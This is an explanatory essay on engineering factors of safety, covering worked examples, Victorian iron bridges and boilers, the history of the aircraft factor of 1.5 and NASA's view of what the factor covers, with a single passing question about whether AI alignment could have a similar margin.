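# Factors of safety: how engineers allow for what they do not know, and whether AI alignment can have a margin

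## What a factor of safety is

A factor of safety is the strength of a structure or machine part divided by the load that engineers expect it to carry. Bridges, boilers, lifting gear, aircraft and spacecraft all have one, usually because a code or regulation sets a minimum. A part with a factor of 1 could carry its expected load but no more, while a part with a factor of 2 would fail at twice that load.

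Load here means any demand on the system, such as weight, wind or pressure. Strength is the largest load the system can bear before it fails in some stated way. Both have the same units, which cancel, so the factor is the same in newtons as in pounds.

A steel rod hangs from a ceiling and holds up a machine. Its cross-section measures 500 square millimetres, and its steel breaks at a stress of 400 megapascals (MPa). Stress is force divided by area, and one megapascal is one newton per square millimetre. The rod therefore breaks at 500 × 400 = 200,000 newtons, or 200 kilonewtons (kN), roughly the weight of 20 tonnes. If the machine weighs 50 kN, the rod's factor of safety is 200 ÷ 50 = 4.

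That factor of 4 applies only to the rod breaking in two. Engineers call each way of failing a failure mode, and each mode has its own strength and so its own factor. Steel usually yields (stretches permanently) well before it breaks. If this steel yields at 250 MPa, the rod yields at 125 kN, and its factor against yielding is only 2.5. Whether yielding counts as failure depends on the rod's job. NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) defines failure broadly as rupture, collapse, excessive deformation, or anything else that leaves a structure unable to carry its specified loads or work as designed.

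Even simple parts have several failure modes. The pseudonymous engineer Dr. Drang (2025), in *Factors of safety*, lists four for an ordinary horizontal beam: it can bend permanently, twist and buckle sideways, buckle locally where it is thin, or fail at a bolt or weld. If the bracket at the top of the rod would pull out of the ceiling at 75 kN, the whole hanger has a factor of safety of 1.5, however strong the rod is.

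### The factor a rule requires and the factor a design achieves

Engineers use "factor of safety" for two numbers, which causes confusion. One is the factor a design achieves, like the rod's 4. The other is the minimum that a code, contract or regulator requires. If the rule for hanging rods requires a factor of 3 against breaking, a designer can check the rod against it in two ways.

The older way is to divide the strength by the factor of safety. Dividing a breaking stress of 400 MPa by 3 gives an allowable stress of 133 MPa, the highest the designer may use. The machine puts 50,000 newtons on 500 square millimetres, a stress of 100 MPa, so the rod passes.

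Aircraft and spacecraft engineers multiply the load instead. US airworthiness rules, which eCFR publishes online, call the largest load expected in service the limit load, and the limit load times the factor of safety the ultimate load. For the rod these are 50 kN and 150 kN. It breaks at 200 kN, so it passes this way too, with some strength to spare. Aerospace engineers express the spare part as a margin of safety, which NASA defines like this:

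margin of safety = strength ÷ (limit load × required factor) − 1

For the rod that is 200 ÷ (50 × 3) − 1 = 0.33. The rod is a third stronger than the rule demands. A thinner rod of 375 square millimetres would have a margin of exactly zero and would still pass. If someone swapped in an 80 kN machine, the margin would be −0.17. The rod would go on holding the machine up, at an achieved factor of 2.5, but the design would break the rule. (Some textbooks define the margin as the achieved factor minus one, which would give the original rod a margin of 3, so it's worth checking which definition a document uses.)

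The achieved factor can fall below the required one without anyone noticing. Civil Engineering Source's *Seeing the whole picture* (2026) describes the Boston molasses tank, which burst on 15 January 1919 and killed 21 people. The owners had specified a factor of 3. Steel was in demand during the war, and the fabricator used thinner plate than specified. The factor calculated after the disaster was about 1.8, which is a margin of −0.4 by NASA's formula. Nobody calculated it while the tank stood, because the owners never hired an engineer or inspector to examine what the fabricator had built.

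But 1.8 is still well above 1, and a tank that was really 1.8 times as strong as its load would not have burst. Civil Engineering Source names metal fatigue from repeated filling and emptying as one contributing cause, and gas from fermentation, after warm molasses was poured on top of cold, as a likely trigger. Thin plate reduced the factor of safety from 3 to 1.8, and effects that the calculation left out used up the rest of the margin.

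An achieved factor can also fall while the structure is in use. A provision added in 2024 to the US rules for transport aircraft requires a warning to the flight crew if a system failure leaves the airplane's strength below 1.25 times its design loads.

### Variation and ignorance

If engineers knew the load and the strength exactly, a factor barely above 1 would be enough. They don't, for two reasons. The encyclopedia article *Safety Factors* distinguishes the variability of conditions, such as differences in strength between pieces of steel, from the uncertainty of human knowledge, including the possibility that the models behind a calculation are wrong.

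Engineers can measure variation by breaking a batch of rods and recording how far the results spread. The boiler engineer Stromeyer (1914), in *Factor of Safety*, showed how much the spread matters. Suppose a steel gives way on average at 15 tons per square inch (about 230 MPa), and ten independent influences, such as its chemistry and casting temperature, each raise or lower that figure by half a ton. (Stromeyer printed one ton, but his totals only work with half.) Ten influences with two outcomes each make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. In 252 of them the influences cancel and the steel gives way at 15 tons. In one, all ten lower the figure and the steel gives way at 10 tons.

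Stromeyer then imagined three lots of steel, with nine tests on each and the same average of 15 tons. In the first lot the results ran from 13 to 17 tons, and by this reasoning about one piece in a thousand would give way at 10. In a more uniform lot, with results from 14 to 16, that piece would give way at 12½, and in a more scattered lot, with results from 11 to 19, at 5. He complained that most engineers of the day applied a factor to the average without looking at the spread. A factor of 3 on the average allows a stress of 5 tons in all three lots. That is far below the strength of the weakest piece anyone should expect in the uniform lot, but it leaves no reserve in the scattered lot, where about one piece in a thousand would give way at that stress.

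Nine tests are weak evidence about one piece in a thousand. The calculation also assumes many small, independent causes, so it leaves out a single large one, such as a hidden crack. The approach is still sound for what it covers, because more tests give a better estimate of the spread, which can justify a smaller factor.

Ignorance doesn't shrink in the same way. Stromeyer gave the example, from his own work, of steels rich in nitrogen or phosphorus, which could do well in the testing machine and then crack in the workshop or later. He tried shearing samples, nicking them and letting them age before bending them, but none of this distinguished the steels that had failed in practice from the reliable ones. Another thousand tests of the same kind would have given a more precise measurement of a property that didn't predict failure.

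A wrong theory can do the same damage. Textbooks of the time taught that a load applied suddenly causes twice the stress of one applied gradually. This is true of a hanging weight. If someone lets go of the 50 kN machine all at once, the pull on the rod peaks at 100 kN and the factor drops from 4 to 2. But engineers had extended the rule to moving loads in general, and Stromeyer pointed out that when two elastic bodies collide, the stress can be far more than double. A designer who trusted the rule could calculate a factor of 2 for a part that was about to break, and testing rods would not reveal the mistake.

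Spare strength can protect against problems nobody foresaw, which is a large part of its appeal. If the rod rusts to half its area, its factor falls from 4 to 2 and the machine stays up, even if the designer never considered rust. This works only when the problem raises the load or lowers the strength, and when the combined effect is smaller than the factor. Dr. Drang gives two famous cases of failure in an unfamiliar mode: the Tacoma Narrows bridge, where engineers did not understand the load, and the brittle fracture of the Liberty ships, where they did not understand one kind of strength. He regards both as failures of the profession rather than of particular engineers.

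Some standards use a separate factor for doubt about the theory. The European space standard, ECSS (2019), includes a "model factor" for how well the mathematical model represents the real structure, and a "project factor" for a design that is still immature and may change. A single overall factor has to cover both measured scatter and ignorance, and nobody can tell from the number how much of it is for each.

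Engineers still call the factor of safety a "factor of ignorance", because it allows for what they do not know. The nickname's origin is obscure, but a similar phrase was in print by April 1914, when the *Colliery Guardian* published Stromeyer's talk. Stromeyer said that engineers in the early nineteenth century had used "factor of safety" to mean merely "measure of our ignorance", and had adopted the grander phrase to inspire confidence in the people who would use the new iron structures. This is one man's account, given about a century later. *Safety Factors* dates the earliest known explicit factors in engineering to the 1860s, so the joke may be younger than Stromeyer believed.

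### Factors now in force

Rules differ a good deal between industries. For steel buildings in the United States, the main document is the *Specification for Structural Steel Buildings* from the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC), which uses a factor of 1.67 for yielding. *Determination of Allowable Strength Design Safety Factors in the 2005 AISC Specification* (Duncan, Fenves and Iwankiw, 2006) explains that this is 1.5 divided by 0.90, a conversion from a newer method with separate factors for loads and strengths. The factor for rupture is 1.5 divided by 0.75, or 2.00. Civil Engineering Source still gave both values as current in 2026. The factor of 1.5 for aircraft is much older and came from experience. The helicopter rules, also on eCFR, use the same number.

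| What the factor applies to | Minimum factor | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Steel in buildings, yielding in tension | 1.67 | AISC 360-22, section D2 |
| Steel in buildings, rupture in tension | 2.00 | AISC 360-22, section D2 |
| Transport airplanes, ultimate load | 1.5 | eCFR, 14 CFR 25.303 |
| Transport helicopters, ultimate load | 1.5 | eCFR, 14 CFR 29.303 |
| Spacecraft, metal parts, ultimate load | 1.4 | NASA, STD-5001B |
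| Spacecraft, safety-critical composites at joints and changes of thickness | 2.0 | NASA, STD-5001B |
| Robotic spacecraft, unpressurised glass, with a load test | 3.0 | NASA, STD-5001B |
| Robotic spacecraft, unpressurised glass, by analysis only | 5.0 | NASA, STD-5001B |

The factors in the table multiply different loads and guard against different failure modes, so they can't be read as a ranking from dangerous to safe. For example, under the building rule, the rod's allowable load is 125 ÷ 1.67 = 75 kN for yielding and 200 ÷ 2.00 = 100 kN for rupture. Yielding governs the design because its allowable load is lower, even though it has the smaller factor. A rod for the 50 kN machine would need about 335 square millimetres of steel.

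Under the airplane rule, the structure must instead carry the limit load without harmful permanent deformation and hold the ultimate load, here 75 kN, for at least three seconds without failing. A rod of 200 square millimetres would just meet both requirements, since it yields at 50 kN and breaks at 80 kN. It uses 40% less steel than the building's rod, and in an airplane every kilogram saved reduces fuel use or allows more payload.

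The two loads are also chosen differently. The limit load on an airplane is meant to be the largest it will meet in service. The usual design load for an office floor is 50 pounds per square foot, and Dr. Drang notes that some real offices exceed it. Committees picked that figure as a sensible value to use with the other requirements in the same standard. Someone who took the factor from one standard and the load from another could end up with a reserve that neither committee intended.

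In the NASA rows, the factor is higher where engineers know less. Glass that has passed a load test needs a factor of 3, and glass that engineers have only analysed needs 5. The factor for uniform composite material can be as low as 1.4, but it rises to 2.0 at joints and changes of thickness, where NASA warns that stresses may be hard to work out. The standard allows the low factors only when service environments and limit loads are well defined, and it assumes materials with well-characterised properties.

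Alignment is the problem of making an AI system's aims and behavior match what its developers and users intend, and nobody yet has a complete theory of how to do it. Engineers were in a similar position when they began building in iron. They had little mathematics and few ways to test their materials, but they still made dependable structures, partly by using a margin. This is why people ask whether alignment could have one.

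## Choosing the number from experience

The first builders in iron mostly based their margins on existing structures. An engineer found girders or boilers that had done a similar job without breaking, worked out the ratio of their strength to their load, and used the same ratio in the new design, without needing to know why it was enough.

*The Design of Structural Ironwork 1850-1890* (Smith, 1992) describes two leading engineers, William Fairbairn and Joseph Locke, checking the iron roof of Lime Street station in Liverpool. They seem to have relied on past experience rather than calculation. Lesser designers copied from large illustrated books of finished structures, and Smith thinks rules of thumb were probably still the usual basis of design in the 1880s and 1890s. Engineers on the Continent spoke of "permissible" stresses instead of factors, but Stromeyer thought this meant only that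 they, too, had chosen certain stresses from experience.

According to *1849-1850 Royal Commission bridge safety factor study*, a summary of a 2015 lecture, a Royal Commission on iron railway bridges asked Charles Fox and other bridge designers what factor of safety to use, got answers from 3 to 7, and chose 6.

### Iron bridges

Victorian engineers used different factors for steady ("dead") loads, such as a bridge's own weight, and moving ("live") loads, such as trains. William Rankine, who published a *Manual of Civil Engineering* in 1862, was one of the authorities they relied on. Fidler, in *Safe Or Working Stresses For Cast Iron Wrought Iron And Steel*, lists a factor of 3 for wrought-iron girders under a dead load, crediting it to the engineer Stoney and to "R.", presumably Rankine. The factor for a live load is 6, credited to Stoney alone. The doubling fits the textbook rule that a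 suddenly applied load produces twice the stress of the same load applied gradually.

For a mixture of the two, Schumann, in *Formulas and Tables for Architects and Engineers* (1873), multiplied each part of the load by its own factor and added the results. With factors of 3 and 6, a girder that carries 20 tons of bridge and 10 tons of traffic needs a strength of (3 × 20) + (6 × 10) = 120 tons. The overall factor is 4, the same as Fidler gives for wrought-iron bridges with mixed loads.

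Engineers raised or lowered these numbers depending on how recent bridges had fared, as Fairbairn described in *Experiments to Determine the Effect of Impact, Vibratory Action* (1864). The designers of the tubular bridges at Conway and the Menai Strait first meant to make them six times as strong as their heaviest load, after deducting half the weight of the tube. They raised this to eight because the principle was new and the material untried. The bridges succeeded, and for several years engineers considered six ample. Contractors then built large numbers of wrought-iron bridges. Many were badly proportioned and made of bad iron, and some were close to breaking at little more than double their permanent load. After a run of failures, many engineers wanted a factor of eight or even ten. Fairbairn believed that Isambard Kingdom Brunel, by contrast, was prepared to load a bridge to between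 a third and two-fifths of its strength, a factor of 3 to 2.5.

The Board of Trade, the government department that oversaw railway safety, settled the matter by limiting the stress in wrought-iron railway bridges to 5 tons per square inch (about 77 MPa) under the heaviest load. Fairbairn asked what principle the figure rested on, and the Board answered by repeating the rule. His formula gave a breaking stress of about 20 tons per square inch for such a girder, so the limit amounted to a factor of safety of 4.

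Fairbairn had two complaints about the rule. Wrought iron resists compression less well than tension, so a girder with too little metal in its top could meet the calculated limit and still fail at about half the expected stress. The rule also did not specify whether the bridge's own weight counted as load, although the wording in *Working Stresses*, a section of the same handbook as Fidler's table, does include it. The 5-ton figure nevertheless governed British bridges and spread to other structures.

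The Board did pay for a test. Between 1860 and 1862 Fairbairn used a water wheel to lower a weight onto a riveted wrought-iron girder and lift it off again, seven or eight times a minute, day and night. The girder spanned 20 feet and had a calculated breaking load of 12 tons. When the girder broke, he patched it and continued the test.

| Load, as a share of breaking load | Factor of safety | Stress in the bottom of the girder (tons per square inch) | Loadings | Result |
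|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 4 | 4.62 | 596,790 | No visible damage |
| 2/7 | 3.5 | 5.46 | 403,210 | No visible damage |
| 2/5 | 2.5 | 7.31 | 5,175 | Broke |
| 1/4, after repair | 4 | 4.62 | 3,124,100 | No visible damage |
| 1/3, after repair | 3 | 6.25 | 313,000 | Broke |

Fairbairn converted loadings into years by assuming 100 a day. At that rate, the girder would have lasted 52 days at a factor of 2.5 and between eight and nine years at a factor of 3, the two ends of the range of factors he attributed to Brunel. He concluded that the Board's 5 tons was an ample standard after all.

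It was only one girder, though, and Fairbairn admitted that the earlier three million loadings might have weakened it before the last run. The machine had also once started by accident with the heaviest weight on, which left the girder permanently bent. His most reassuring figure, that a bridge with a factor of 4 would last 328 years, assumed that the bridge could withstand 12 million loadings, but he had tested only about three million.

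Fairbairn had already shown that the customary factor could also be higher than necessary. Earlier writers had thought it unsafe to load cast iron beyond a third of its breaking weight. From 1837 to 1844 he left weights hanging on cast-iron bars, some of them within a tenth of the breaking load. The heaviest weight broke some bars at once and another after 37 days, but others held for years with almost no change. Engineers could not have known from the inherited number alone that a factor of 3 was generous for a steady load on sound cast iron and too low for a repeated load on a wrought-iron girder.

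### Boilers

Boiler engineers argued from accident records. *Modern Steam Practice* reports that Rankine and others wanted a factor of 8 because they treated steam as a live load. The Manchester Steam Users Association, which Fairbairn had founded to prevent explosions, considered 4 enough for a well-built, regularly examined boiler, and few of the boilers it guaranteed had accidents. Common practice was about 6. Old box-shaped boilers had a factor of about 4, and their accident rate was no worse.

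This is decent evidence that 6 was more than many boilers needed. But the old boilers worked at only 10 to 30 pounds per square inch, and the Association's inspectors examined its boilers. Anyone who copied the 4 without the inspections would have left out part of what kept those boilers safe. *Modern Steam Practice* warns that a factor of 4 might not do for ships, where boilers often could not be examined as carefully.

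The same book makes a bolder argument from boilers with a nominal factor of 6. Through oversight or ignorance, some had much weaker parts, and these often showed no sign of distress after many years. If the weak parts were strong enough, the book argues, the extra strength everywhere else was useless weight. That follows only for the pressures those boilers had actually met, and a stuck safety valve might have raised the pressure enough to break the weak parts.

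Handbooks summarized this kind of experience in tables. *Machinists' and Draftsmen's Handbook* gives steel a factor of safety of 5 in buildings, 7 in bridges, 10 in general machinery and 15 in rolling mills, and offers the figures only as a guide.

### How aircraft went from 2.0 to 1.5

The best-documented case is the factor of 1.5 for aircraft. In *Factor of Safety – USAF Design Practice* (1978), Muller and Schmid reconstructed its history, largely from the recollections of two engineers who had helped write the rules, A. Epstein of the Army Air Corps and F. R. Shanley of the civil aviation authority.

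Aviation began with a much larger number. In September 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote to his father that he was building his machine to hold about five times his weight and testing every piece. He saw "no possible chance of its breaking while in the air."

By the 1920s US designers worked with load factors. An airplane's load factor is the load on it divided by its weight. It is 1 in level flight and rises when the pilot pulls out of a dive, and engineers give it in units of G. The rules set an ultimate load factor that each type of airplane had to reach without failing, but they didn't limit what the pilot could do. Engineers generally assumed a factor of safety of 2.0, meaning they expected that an airplane built for 12G would probably meet no more than 6G. Muller and Schmid call this assumption more of an opinion, based on limited data about typical maneuvers.

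Flight tests soon undermined it. In 1924 James Doolittle reached 7.8G in a sharp pull-up in a fighter designed for 8.5G, which left a factor of 1.09. The Army raised the requirement for fighters to 12G. Ebner (1957), in *The Problem of Structural Safety with Particular Reference to Safety Requirements*, described this as a safety factor of roughly 1.5 on the measured loads. Pilots later reached 10G in a Navy fighter and, in 1930, 9G in an Army PW-9 designed for 12G. The PW-9 flight left a factor of 1.33, but this time nobody raised the requirement.

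The PW-9 tests also measured the forces on the tail, and two reports drew opposite conclusions from them because they assumed different factors of safety. The measured tail loads were about two-thirds of the design loads, or 67 if the design load is 100. The first report assumed that a tail needed a factor of 2.0, which calls for a strength of about 133, so it recommended higher design loads. The second assumed a factor of 1.5. Since 67 × 1.5 is about 100, the existing design loads looked about right, and the report treated this as support for 1.5, the factor it had assumed. Muller and Schmid observe that nobody could have established either number statistically, and that someone could equally have argued for 1.33 from the 9G pull-up.

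The Air Corps first wrote a factor of 1.5 into its requirements in 1930, for tail loads only. The old tail loads were admittedly arbitrary. Under the new method, engineers calculated the tail force needed to balance the airplane at every wing angle in steady, unpowered flight. They adjusted it for speed, then added 50 percent, which they called a factor of safety for material.

Opinion about the rest of the airplane was moving the same way. Epstein recalled that pilots were flying to two-thirds of the ultimate load factor and beyond without damaging the structures. Shanley favored 1.5 because it kept the permitted loads high. An airplane built to withstand 12G could fly to 8G under a factor of 1.5, but only to 6G under a factor of 2.0. Engineers kept the existing ultimate loads and raised the permitted limit to match how pilots were already flying, so the drop from 2.0 to 1.5 did not require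 taking metal out of any airplane.

To enforce such a limit, they needed a clear boundary for flight. They got one from the V-G diagram, usually credited to Richard Rhode, which plots speed (V) against acceleration (G). Its lines mark the most the wing can lift at each speed, the highest permitted load factor and the fastest permitted dive. An airplane that stays inside these lines should suffer no significant permanent deformation.

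The Army and Navy disagreed about how to use the diagram. The Navy used different factors for different parts and maneuvers. An Air Corps study recommended one factor for everything, and picked 1.5 because the tail rule had set a precedent. The study also considered designing for the highest accelerations on record, which would have raised the ultimate load factor to 15.75, but the engineers rejected this because of the added weight. They drew the top of the diagram from the load factors already in use.

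In March 1934 the Air Corps made 1.5 a formal requirement in its handbook for airplane designers. Civil regulators kept the implied 2.0 until 1933 and adopted a minimum of 1.5 in their 1934 revision, which Ebner dates to October. Epstein proposed the words "limit" and "ultimate" for the two loads while writing a 1936 Air Corps specification.

Other countries chose different factors based on their experience. Germany used both 2.0 and 1.8 before settling on 1.8 in 1936. Ebner compared the German and American rules by including the loads as well as the factors. For very heavy airplanes, later American rules multiplied a load factor of 2.5 by a factor of safety of 1.5, giving 3.75, while the German rules multiplied 2.0 by 1.8, giving 3.6. The American airplane therefore had to be slightly stronger, despite its lower factor of safety. Ebner called both the loads and the factors empirical quantities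 with hardly any physical significance.

Britain used 2.0 until 1936, by Ebner's account, and later lowered the factor to 1.5. The argument was still going on when Montagnon, in *The case for factors of safety of 1.5 instead of 2.0* (1944), proposed 1.5 for all design strength requirements. He wanted to begin with the flight envelope for symmetric maneuvers, in which both wings carry the same load. He would have redrawn that envelope at the same time to fit V-g records, which are recordings of speed and acceleration in flight. Changing the two together makes sense because a lower factor on a more realistic load can leave the airplane about as strong as before.

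### The aluminium story

Many engineers have heard a neater explanation, that the number came from an aluminium alloy called 24ST, which breaks at about 1.5 times the stress at which it yields. If a part made of it is just strong enough not to yield at the limit load, it should break at about 1.5 times that load. On this account, the factor of 1.5 required no strength beyond what was already needed to prevent yielding.

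The dates suggest that the factor of 1.5 did not come from the properties of the alloy 24ST. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen point out in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft* that the Air Corps adopted 1.5 for tail loads before it began using 24ST. It was using 17ST at the time, which Epstein noted would have given a factor of 1.7. He said that material properties were not a consideration.

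Zipay and colleagues also reprint strengths from a 1940 manual, including these:

| Material | Breaking strength (psi) | Yield strength (psi) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spruce, bending | 9,400 | 6,200 | 1.52 |
| Spruce, compression | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1.25 |
| 1025 steel | 55,000 | 36,000 | 1.53 |
| X-4130 steel, thin plate and tube | 95,000 | 75,000 | 1.27 |
| 17ST aluminium sheet | 55,000 | 32,000 | 1.72 |
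| 24ST aluminium sheet | 62,000 | 40,000 | 1.55 |
| 24SRT aluminium sheet | 65,000 | 50,000 | 1.30 |

The table is weaker evidence than the dates. Zipay and colleagues write that the other airframe materials of the time did not have a ratio of 1.5, but spruce in bending and 1025 steel come very close. A designer in 1930 could have noticed the match in steel and wood, without any aluminium. Muller and Schmid think the match supported the choice of 1.5 but did not cause it. Shanley objected to the whole idea because it does not apply to parts that fail by buckling, and because parts in tension nearly always fail first at a joint, where much of the metal's strength goes unused.

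In 1939 the head of the structures branch at Wright Field, the Air Corps engineering center, seriously considered lowering the factor. He took it to be the ratio of a metal's breaking strength to its yield strength, and newer alloys yielded closer to their breaking strength. He left the factor unchanged after someone explained that it covered other uncertainties, though engineers still argue about which ones.

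Epstein later wrote that the factor "was an opinion of what was representative of service flight operations". Modlin and Zipay (2014), in *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft*, agree that nobody could have supported 1.5 with statistics at the time. The evidence was that airplanes with an inferred factor of 1.5 were flying safely.

### Survivors and new designs

A good service record was still real evidence, because airplanes in service meet gusts, heavy-handed pilots, worn parts and imperfect rivets in whatever combinations occur, while a calculation includes only the effects somebody thought of. If a few hundred airplanes fly for years without breaking, their reserve has been enough for all of those effects together, including any that nobody has named. Regulators can also check a rule by its results. In *Load Factors and Stability*, Crowe (1936) defended Britain's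 empirical strength rules by arguing that failures in the air from lack of strength were extremely rare. Such failures accounted for about 6 percent of civil accidents, and Crowe did not think this justified complacency.

The evidence comes mostly from aircraft that survived. *Note on Aircraft Structural Failures and Factors for Safety*, a reply to a paper that had drawn on V-g records, objects that nearly all such records came from aircraft that had not broken up. The flights that matter most for choosing a factor are those in which the load exceeded the strength, and they are largely missing. If one flight in 100,000 meets a gust that would break the wing, the records from 10,000 safe flights will probably look reassuring. Montagnon's proposal also relied on V-g records, so the objection applies to it. In *A Philosophy of Strength Factors*, Pugsley (1944) offered a partial remedy by relating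 strength factors to accident rates, which include the airplanes that broke, as well as to the frequency of different loads.

Engineers also can't learn from survival how much of the margin was necessary. Aircraft that fly safely with a factor of 1.5 might have needed 1.4 or only 1.1. If engineers keep lowering the factor as long as nothing breaks, they will find the true requirement by going below it. Fairbairn's history of iron bridges partly fits this pattern, although bad iron and bad proportions caused much of the damage.

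Experience is least reliable for a design unlike the earlier ones. Fidler's table gives a factor of 4 for steel bridges, the same as for wrought iron. A single number carried over from iron doesn't account for differences between steels. *Bearing Strength*, a section on working stresses, advises loading very hard steel with little ductility to a smaller share of its breaking stress than mild steel.

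A rule can also depend on an unstated condition. In the 1920s the Army and Navy required a wing at a low angle to the air, as at the start of a dive recovery, to withstand only two-thirds of the load they required at a high angle. Lift is proportional to a lift coefficient, which depends on the wing's angle, and to the square of the speed. The rule was based on a low-angle coefficient of a quarter of the maximum, so an airplane would have to fly twice as fast to produce the full high-angle load at the low angle. Airplanes of the time could not do that, and Muller and Schmid consider the reduced load realistic for them. By the same arithmetic, an airplane flying at more than about 1.6 times the speed at which it reached full load at the high angle would exceed the two-thirds figure. The slow airplanes of the time never flew that fast, so years of flying them safely could not have revealed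 this.

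## Deciding what the number has to cover

The engineers who settled on a factor of 1.5 for aircraft did not agree on a list of the dangers it was supposed to cover. Designers still need that list. If a stress calculation could be 10% off, or a batch of metal might be weak, a designer has to know whether the factor already allows for it or the part needs more metal.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson and his co-authors present the factor of safety as an allowance for almost every kind of ignorance. But Zipay and colleagues, who worked on spacecraft structures at NASA, say that the aerospace factor covers only three things, and that engineers who rely on it for other problems have misunderstood it.

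### The case for an allowance for ignorance

Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, lists five things that safety factors compensate for, according to standard accounts of structural mechanics:

- loads higher than expected
- materials worse than expected
- an imperfect theory of how the part fails
- failure modes that nobody knows about
- human error, for example in the design

Some textbooks list more uncertainties. The one by Budynas and Nisbett, quoted in *Positivism in Newtonian Mechanics* (2024), includes doubt about whether mathematical models are valid and, separately, "uncertainty as to the length of any list of uncertainties".

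Hansson's argument starts from the distinction in decision theory between risk and uncertainty. Under risk, the probabilities are known, as they are to a roulette player. Someone choosing between two dinner parties faces uncertainty, because nobody can give the probabilities or perhaps even list the possible outcomes. Engineers face both. They may know from experience how often a component fails, but they can't give a probability for how people will react to a new design. For example, drivers with better brakes have driven faster or braked later.

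Loads and materials vary, and engineers can often describe the variation with a probability distribution. In theory they could use the distribution alone to work out how much strength to add, but data are scarce at the extremes. Suppose a type of timber has an average strength of 40 MPa and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 8 MPa. The test results might fit two common curves, the gamma and the lognormal, about equally well. Both curves put 15 or 16% of the pieces below 32 MPa, but the lognormal puts about 3 pieces in a million below 16 MPa, and the gamma about 47. A designer aiming for a one-in-a-million chance of failure needs to know which curve is right, and a few hundred tests can't show that. Hansson considers this a major reason engineers use safety factors even against dangers they would rather treat as probabilities.

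The other items on the list are mistakes in the theory or in how somebody applied it. More data won't necessarily help with these, because no calculation can include an accurate correction for the possibility that it is wrong. An engineer could raise the calculated probability of failure to allow for mistakes, but the size of the increase would come from another calculation or a guess, which could also be wrong.

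Hansson gives the example of a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A risk analysis shows that lifeboats would cost over $1 billion for each life they saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer would fit them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong, with disastrous results. Spare strength in a beam similarly protects against mistakes without the designer needing to know how likely each one is.

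In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) conclude that calculated probabilities of failure and safety factors complement each other. Probabilities help engineers set priorities and judge how much a safety measure achieves, but in most applications there is too much uncertainty to treat the result as an objective chance of failure. Engineers therefore still need safety factors for dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

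This is a good argument for having a reserve, but it doesn't help engineers choose its size. If nobody can put a probability on an unknown failure mode, engineers can't tell whether a factor of 1.5 or 3 is enough to cover it, and they have to rely on experience again.

Unknown failure modes are also the hardest item on the list to defend. Hansson mentions separate factors for permanent deformation and fatigue, but a designer can't apply a factor to a mode that nobody has thought of. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, makes the more general point that a model's error bars don't widen to allow for something the analyst left out, because it doesn't appear in the results at all. One example is flutter in aircraft, a vibration that draws energy from the air flowing past until the structure breaks. Flutter depends on stiffness, mass and speed, so a wing made from a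 stronger metal with the same stiffness and weight would have a higher factor against breaking but would still flutter at the same speed.

A factor sometimes covers a failure mode it wasn't meant for. Fairbairn expressed his girder's factor of 4 in terms of a single breaking load, but the factor also held off fatigue for more than three million loadings, because lower stress slows fatigue. That protection was limited, and an engineer who didn't understand fatigue would have had it only by luck.

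### NASA's shorter list

Zipay and colleagues wrote partly out of frustration. They kept meeting competent engineers who had learned about the factor on the job, from colleagues, and had picked up wrong ideas about what it was for. They accept three uses:

- loads in service that accidentally exceed the limit load
- bending or twisting beyond the limit load that could endanger the structure
- parts that are within the drawing's tolerance but thinner than the stress analysis assumed

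The allowance for thickness exists because a large spacecraft has tens of thousands of parts, and analysts need simple assumptions about them. Suppose a drawing accepts sheet metal between 1.8 and 2.2 mm thick. Under the Space Shuttle rules, analysts had to use the smaller of the average thickness (2.0 mm) and 1.10 times the minimum (1.98 mm) for parts where strength was critical. A 1.8 mm sheet would pass inspection, but its stress in simple tension would be 10% higher than calculated. With a factor of 1.4, that leaves 1.4 ÷ 1.10 = 1.27 for everything else.

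The rules for the International Space Station were stricter. Analysts had to use the minimum thickness in their calculations for pressure vessels, parts that could buckle, and parts that carried a load alone. The station was going to stay in orbit for more than 15 years without inspection or repair, and would face loads that nobody could anticipate during design. Because the calculations already allow for thin sheets, the whole factor of safety is left for those loads.

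The NASA engineers also name four things that the factor does not cover, and give reasons for each.

Zipay and colleagues argue that the factor of safety is not meant to cover errors in the structural analysis. The factor evolved to let a vehicle survive loads above the limit without becoming prohibitively heavy. Engineers need a correct analysis to know how much reserve the vehicle has and to judge any unexpected load that comes up later. Zipay and colleagues add that the factor is older than digital computers and finite element software (which divides a structure into many small pieces and calculates the stress in each), so no part of it can have been meant to cover errors from those tools.

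Extra strength can't make up for a poor design, in which the designer misunderstood the loads, chose the wrong material or gave the part a bad shape.

Engineers account for **variation in materials** before they apply the factor. For most aerospace alloys, they use statistically based strength values. An "A-basis" value is a strength that at least 99% of the material should exceed, with 95% confidence. Some experienced analysts had told the NASA engineers that the factor could also make up for a part whose metal was weaker than the figure in the analysis. The NASA engineers say this is simply incorrect.

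Quality control is the remedy for **manufacturing mistakes** such as misdrilled holes, the wrong fasteners and even missing components. The analysis assumes that the factory built the vehicle to the drawings, or that someone reviewed each discrepancy and found it harmless.

The argument about materials is the strongest of these, because engineers who use A-basis values have already added weight to protect against weak material. The argument about computers is weaker. Engineers in 1930 had no finite element software, but the factor could have been meant to cover the crude approximations in their hand calculations.

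### What engineers believed in the 1930s

Early records suggest that the factor of safety for airplanes was meant to cover many kinds of uncertainty. Muller and Schmid quote the explanation that persuaded the head of structures at Wright Field to leave the factor unchanged in 1939: it "is tied in with the many uncertainties in airplane design", such as fatigue, inaccuracies in stress analysis, and sheet metal that differs from its nominal thickness. According to the same explanation, the factor might also give an airplane some extra strength under shellfire.

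A slightly older account is even broader. Of the two reports on the PW-9 flight tests, the one that favored 1.5 described the 50% margin as an allowance for possible imperfections in materials, approximations in analysis and a general lack of knowledge about loads.

| Danger | PW-9 report | 1939 explanation | Hansson | Zipay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loads above those expected | Covered | Shellfire only | Covered | Covered |
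| Weak material | Covered | Not mentioned | Covered | Excluded |
| Thin parts within tolerance | Not mentioned | Covered | Not mentioned | Covered |
| Inaccurate analysis | Covered | Covered | Covered | Excluded |
| Fatigue | Not mentioned | Covered | Covered, by a separate factor | Not mentioned |
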